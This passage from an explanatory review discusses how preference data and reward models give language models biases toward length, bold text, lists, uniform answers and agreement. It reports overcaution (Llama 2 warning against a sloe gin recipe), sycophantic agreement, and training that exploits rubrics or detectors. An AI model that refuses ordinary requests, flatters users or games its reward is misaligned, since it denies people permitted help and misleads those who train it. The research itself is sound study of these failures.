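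Other data show a much smaller effect of length. In the preference dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Developers have also worked for years to reduce the bias towards longer answers, and have sometimes overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics problems, while recent ones can penalize them.

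A reward model can learn a formatting bias from very few judgments. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added false labels to a set of about 72,000 pairs. In 0.7% of the training pairs, roughly 500, the label favoured a bold version of an answer over the same text in plain type. In another 1.4%, it favoured a version laid out as a list. The answers in each of these pairs differed only in formatting, so the model could fit the labels only by rewarding the formatting. The resulting reward model scored bold text higher 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Filtering out affected pairs reduced the bias but made the reward model substantially worse on a general benchmark.

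Unnecessary refusals need a different explanation, because people usually dislike them. In the PRISM ratings, Chen and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in refusal language was associated with a rating 2.14 points lower. Yet when Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 how to make sloe gin, a liqueur made from gin and berries, the response warned that the recipe might be illegal or toxic and advised against trying it. One example can't prove the cause, but Llama 2's separate safety reward is a likely one, because a judge who only has to pick the safer answer has little reason to fault a refusal.

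Users' complaints may do little to correct this. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in one public set of conversations and less than 1% in another, and that negative feedback was mostly about unsatisfactory answers rather than refusals.

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. After preference training, the answers to between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, all had the same meaning for a given question. That may be good for a factual question, but it would be a serious loss for someone who wants ten ideas for a story.

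Part of the cause may lie in the judgments. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour typical answers, those the base model already considers likely, even over equally correct alternatives. Suppose this preference adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the reward. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the best policy becomes

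$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 5. If the reference model wrote three kinds of story 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the trained model would write them 92%, 7% and 1% of the time.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites research showing that sampling more randomly from a model can't restore the variety that training has removed. But the loss isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that some models were too varied for their task, and that further training on examples could raise or lower variety to bring it closer to the target.

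### Whether finer feedback prevents these effects

Most of this research can't isolate the effect of detail, because the source, amount and detail of the feedback change together. The coarse signal OpenAI added came from different people and arrived alongside other changes. Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ in their annotators, prompts and instructions. A clean test would have the same people judge the same answers using several forms of feedback, with the same total time for each form, then compare the behaviour of the models trained on each.

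There are still good reasons to expect detailed feedback to help. Developers can weight each reward separately, as Wu and colleagues did to shorten answers, and marking specific errors avoids penalising the correct sentences around them.

With separate information about agreement, a developer could also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose

$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, A(x,y)$$

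for prompts that contain a false claim, where $A(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the claim and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that the right $\lambda$ stops training from increasing agreement while changing the resulting policy as little as possible. In the example of long answers, a penalty of 0.405 on length would restore the original share exactly. The correction depends on a reliable way to detect agreement, and they warn that training could exploit the detector's mistakes.

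Written comments can also reveal biases that a questionnaire misses. In the PRISM data, people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in other conversations. The priorities they stated in an earlier survey, such as factuality or creativity, didn't predict how much weight they gave to length.

Asking for more detailed feedback doesn't help people notice what they would otherwise miss. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive answers even though the form asked specifically about factual errors. In another test, the workers marked answers to the wrong prompt as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor opinion of the whole answer evidently affected their judgment of its parts. A separate reward for accuracy would inherit both biases unless the judges had more time, better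 evidence or more knowledge.

More detailed criteria can introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with AI judges whose rubrics either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the rubrics that emphasized these values. But the researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

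Each added score gives training another target to exploit, as happened with rubrics and with Cursor's Composer, and correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Some of the change may come directly from brevity, since shorter answers have less room for caveats.

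A reward model's benchmark score can't reveal this kind of substitution, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of answers and the trained policy will produce different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction and a harmful one can look identical on such a test, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in it. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another problem.
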